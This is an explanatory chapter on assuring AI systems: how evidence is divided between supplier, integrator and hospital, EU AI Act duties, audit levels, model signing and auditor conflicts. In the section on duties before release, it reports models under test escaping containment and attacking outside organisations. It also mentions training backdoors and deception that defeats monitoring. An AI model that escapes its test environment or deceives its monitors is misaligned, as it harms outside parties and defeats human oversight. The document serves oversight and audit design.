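On the last day of service, the integrator should close the assistant's accounts, because a forgotten account that can still read patient records is a hazard. It should keep the logs, the test results and, if the licence allows, a copy of the model, since an injury may come to light years later. A supplier that has published a model's weights cannot fully retire the model. It can stop supporting the model and warn the users it knows about, but copies will keep running in products whose owners never see the warning.

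## Who provides the evidence and who checks it

Suppose a nurse notices that the medication-order assistant has begun to confuse two drugs with similar names. The hospital can count the errors but cannot inspect how the assistant works. The integrator knows that its software has not changed, so it suspects the model. The model's supplier has just released a new version, but nobody has told it about the errors. The three organisations can find the cause only by sharing what they know, and an assessor checking the assistant's safety case needs information from all of them.

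| Layer | Main evidence | Who holds it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, filters and samples of labels | The model's supplier | An outside assessor or regulator with access to the supplier's records |
| Test data | Past orders and pharmacists' labels | The integrator and the hospital | Pharmacists who took no part in the labelling |
| Model in general | Training records and tests of dangerous capabilities | The supplier | An outside assessor or regulator |
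| Model in this job | Error rate on drug orders | The integrator | The assessor of the finished product |
| Interfaces | Contract tests, planted instructions and tool logs | The integrator | Outside security testers |
| Whole system | Hazard analysis, ward trials and the safety case | The integrator, with the hospital's help | The assessor of the finished product |
| System in use | Blocked drafts, pharmacists' corrections and injuries | The hospital | The hospital's safety staff and the medical regulator |

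Outsiders rarely check the supplier's evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators of leading models get the same access as ordinary customers. Evaluators almost never see training data or even basic records of how the supplier trained the model.

### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the supplier of a general-purpose model, the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. In the running example, these would be the model's supplier, the integrator and the hospital.

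The supplier must write technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand, and give integrators a shorter version. The shorter version covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, the format of its inputs and outputs, how to build it into a product, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not have to include an error rate for any particular job. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the law classes the model as a systemic risk.

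Suppliers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Brundage and colleagues note that the code also calls for outside evaluation, at least where signatories can find qualified evaluators. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed.

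The integrator does not normally receive the full report. This protects sensitive details, such as how a model performed in tests on biological weapons. But it also means that the integrator, which knows the hospital well, gets much less of the detailed safety evidence than an office that knows nothing about the hospital.

As the provider of a high-risk system, the integrator would have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The hospital would have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the assistant, keep its logs and tell the integrator about serious incidents. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. This rule gives a small integrator a reason to ask for both, though it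 may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier.

Companies can take on new duties by changing someone else's product. Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the law did not make clear when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a supplier. Commission guidelines published that July set a rough threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company whose modification uses more than that takes on a supplier's duties, but only for the modification. If the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup>. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred thousand drug orders might take about 10<sup>20</sup>, or 100,000 times less than the threshold, so the integrator would not become the model's supplier.

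The rule for finished systems depends on purpose rather than computing power. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts another AI system for a high-risk use. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors see first would become a provider, even if it had not changed the model.

The Act relies heavily on self-assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration. AI in a medical device follows the device's approval route, which usually includes an outside assessment. The medication-order assistant would probably take this route. A general-purpose model needs no outside approval before sale.

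These duties begin on different dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under other safety laws, such as medical devices |

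The two high-risk dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They replaced the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. The enforcement powers still began on time. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine suppliers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

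The delay was partly because the harmonised standards, including the one on datasets, were late. The draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. When a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Duties before release

In the summer of 2026, AI models caused harm before their release. OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

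Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the replies and had not opened formal proceedings, but might do so in December or January.

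The companies have a serious legal defence. A commentary republished as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains how three of the Act's definitions fit together. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that an experimental model creates no duties until the company releases it.

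Other parts of the Act support a wider reading. Model suppliers must assess systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The research exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase is hard to apply to a test that was meant to stay inside a laboratory. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Act's preamble leaves room for this, because it exempts a company's own model only if the internal use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

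The case for early duties is strongest for a model the company later sells, because the supplier cannot assess the risks of development after it has ended, and weakest for an experiment the company always meant to delete. Reporting duties are also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

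Whatever the courts decide, a law that applied only after release would miss dangers that arise earlier. In the United States, a prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight, with limits that include where it may fly. An equivalent for AI might require evidence that the test environment can contain the model, but not that the model is already safe enough to sell.

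### Internal auditors, outside assessors and regulators

A company's internal auditors usually have access to the most evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers it audits. Such a team could take on the assurance role in the EU's code of practice, though the code does not require companies to have one.

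Internal auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance, such as who can approve a release. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they also cost the most, cause the most delay and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. A company that wanted a good audit record cheaply would therefore be tempted to concentrate on governance audits, but it could follow its release procedure perfectly and still approve a bad model.

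A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an in-house chief auditor bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed arrangement because employees can handle the most sensitive material while outsiders add expertise and independence. Even so, the board may not want to hear bad news, especially if the company's founder dominates it. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public on its own.

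Outside assessors are more independent, but most depend on the company for access and some for money. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million a year for audits and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and some of its audits covered work that its own consultants had helped to design.

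Regulators can demand documents and punish companies, but they struggle to recruit people who could earn much more at an AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute is unusually well resourced, with more than 100 technical employees and a budget of about £66 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety assessment of leading models. They favour private auditors under public supervision. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in who does the work.

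Aviation also has a shortage of experts, which the FAA eases by authorising some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than a visiting inspector could, and the agency would need far more staff without them. But the aircraft maker still pays them and decides on their promotions.

According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing eventually certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of its authorised staff reported "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

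Delegation could work for routine AI checks that someone else can repeat, such as confirming that a test set contains no duplicate orders. It is poorly suited to deciding whether to release a model under commercial pressure, because that is when the employee who should object has the most to lose by objecting.

### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. AALs describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company justifies, whereas aviation's assurance levels depend on how bad a failure would be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

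| Level | Time and approximate cost | What the auditors can use | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, some internal documents and a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's workings, training and test logs, past incidents and wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
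| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered a few existing reviews to be at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced of them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

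An AAL-2 audit can miss problems outside its samples. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year, 5 of which broke its own rules, and the auditors examine 20 at random. There is about a 59% chance that they see none of the five. If the company chooses the 20 decisions, the auditors learn even less from them.

An accurate audit can also examine the wrong thing. A company may protect its public model well but have an internal version with fewer safeguards and access to more tools. Or it may store the public model's weights on a poorly protected computer, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the public service's filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

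The hospital would still need its own evidence, because an AAL-4 audit might show conclusively that the supplier had no secret training runs without showing how often its model confuses two drugs.

### An early trial and a young market

Few methods for assessing finished AI systems have been tested in practice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed one and tried it on two systems. The assessor interviews everyone involved, from managers to users, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a grid to grade the work and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading" at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring. The overall grades include one for inadequate access, so a company that refuses to show its records cannot get a good grade by default.

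The first trial covered a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four people. Managers had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, without good evidence that it would work. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". For the second trial, the researchers held seven interviews about a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people after a decision but had no way to find out.

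Both findings are useful, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed them. But the trials tested only part of the method, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They also applied their own method and did not check whether either organisation later improved. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

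The researchers also interviewed six experts, most of whom thought the method was sound. One considered it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not "fathom" any past employer submitting to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies currently lack incentives to submit to it. They recommend that a company that can afford only one assessment do it early. An assessor who asks the hospital's pharmacists what they need before the integrator builds anything might save more money than one who arrives a week before launch.

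The UK has tried to develop a market for this work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors made up only a small part of the market. The roadmap identified four problems: buyers cannot easily judge the quality of an assessment, too few people have the right mix of skills, assessors struggle to get information from developers, and testing methods need more research.

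The department planned to bring experts together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, but thought it was too early to certify assessors. This makes sense because a certificate would have little value until people agree on what a competent assessor should be able to do. But a hospital that wants an assessor now has no easy way to choose one. The roadmap may no longer reflect UK policy, because the government that published it has since been replaced.

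### Component inventories and signed files

In December 2021, researchers revealed a severe security flaw in Log4j, free software that other programs use to record their activity. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained it. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions, would have let them do much of that search by querying a database.

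An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The integrator of the medication-order assistant already keeps a record of versions, and the bill of materials would add any fine-tuning data and each component's supplier and licence. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for this information. If a supplier discovered that attackers had poisoned a dataset, integrators could look up which of their products used a model trained on it.

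An inventory is useful only if it is complete and current. The integrator can list what it bought but relies on the supplier to say what went into the model.

A supplier can sign the digital fingerprints of its model files with a secret key, and the integrator can check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, this shows only that the files are the ones the keyholder signed. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models.

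A signature establishes a model's identity and origin, but not its safety. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the supplier would sign the backdoored model and every signature check would pass. An attacker who stole the key could sign a different model in the supplier's name. The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 could have carried a valid signature, because it was what the supplier meant to deliver.

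An integrator that rents a model over the internet has no files to check, but it can send the same set of questions each day and look for changes in the answers. If a new version answers 2% of such questions differently, the chance of seeing at least one difference in 200 questions is 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%. This test assumes that an unchanged model always gives the same answers. Many services do not guarantee that, so in practice the integrator has to compare patterns over repeated runs. A change in the answers would give the integrator reason to investigate, but would not show what the supplier had changed.

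### Cost, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Assessment costs are hardest on small companies. A $300,000 outside assessment of the medication-order assistant would cost about 41 cents per order in the first year if only one hospital used the assistant, or less than half a cent if a hundred similar hospitals did. The expense of an assessment might keep a new company with one customer from launching, though a large supplier would hardly notice it.

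One reply is to match the depth of the assessment to the danger, so that a tool for drafting staff newsletters needs far less assessment than one for drafting prescriptions. Another is to assess shared components once and let every integrator use the results, which works only if the supplier's report states clear conditions of use. Williams and colleagues also warn that uniform rules could burden small companies without addressing the largest risks, because modifiers range from individuals to large corporations.

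Suppliers also worry about trade secrets, because having a model copied could cost them more than any fine for keeping auditors out. Other industries already let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Before a merger, for example, a separate team may study a rival's confidential figures in a secure room and take no part in business decisions that the figures could influence. An AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises and publish a conclusion without the underlying data.

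New technology may let auditors test a company's AI models without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used protected areas of computer chips, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until such methods work on large models, companies will have to trust auditors with some secrets, even though a contract cannot reverse the leak of a model.

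The conflict of interest is harder to remove when the assessed company pays. Auditors can disclose their financial ties, refuse consulting work from the same client and wait before taking a job there. Some professions become concerned when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. That threshold would be hard to apply to AI because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Insurers or a public fund could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works best and do not recommend one.

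Some of the best evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone, but AI regulators could adopt all the changes together.

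The last objection is that companies will produce paperwork and present it as proof of safety. Kim and colleagues share this concern and suggest studying whether regular publication of assessment reports would put more pressure on companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and use their judgement instead of following a fixed checklist, and they want a separate body to inspect the auditors' work.

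That body could test assessors the way the integrator tests pharmacists. It could plant 29 known faults in copies of real systems, such as a mislabelled dataset, an unrecorded model update or a switched-off filter, and send them to assessors without revealing where the faults were. This would make it easy to identify an assessor who wrote a well-organised report but missed half of the faults.
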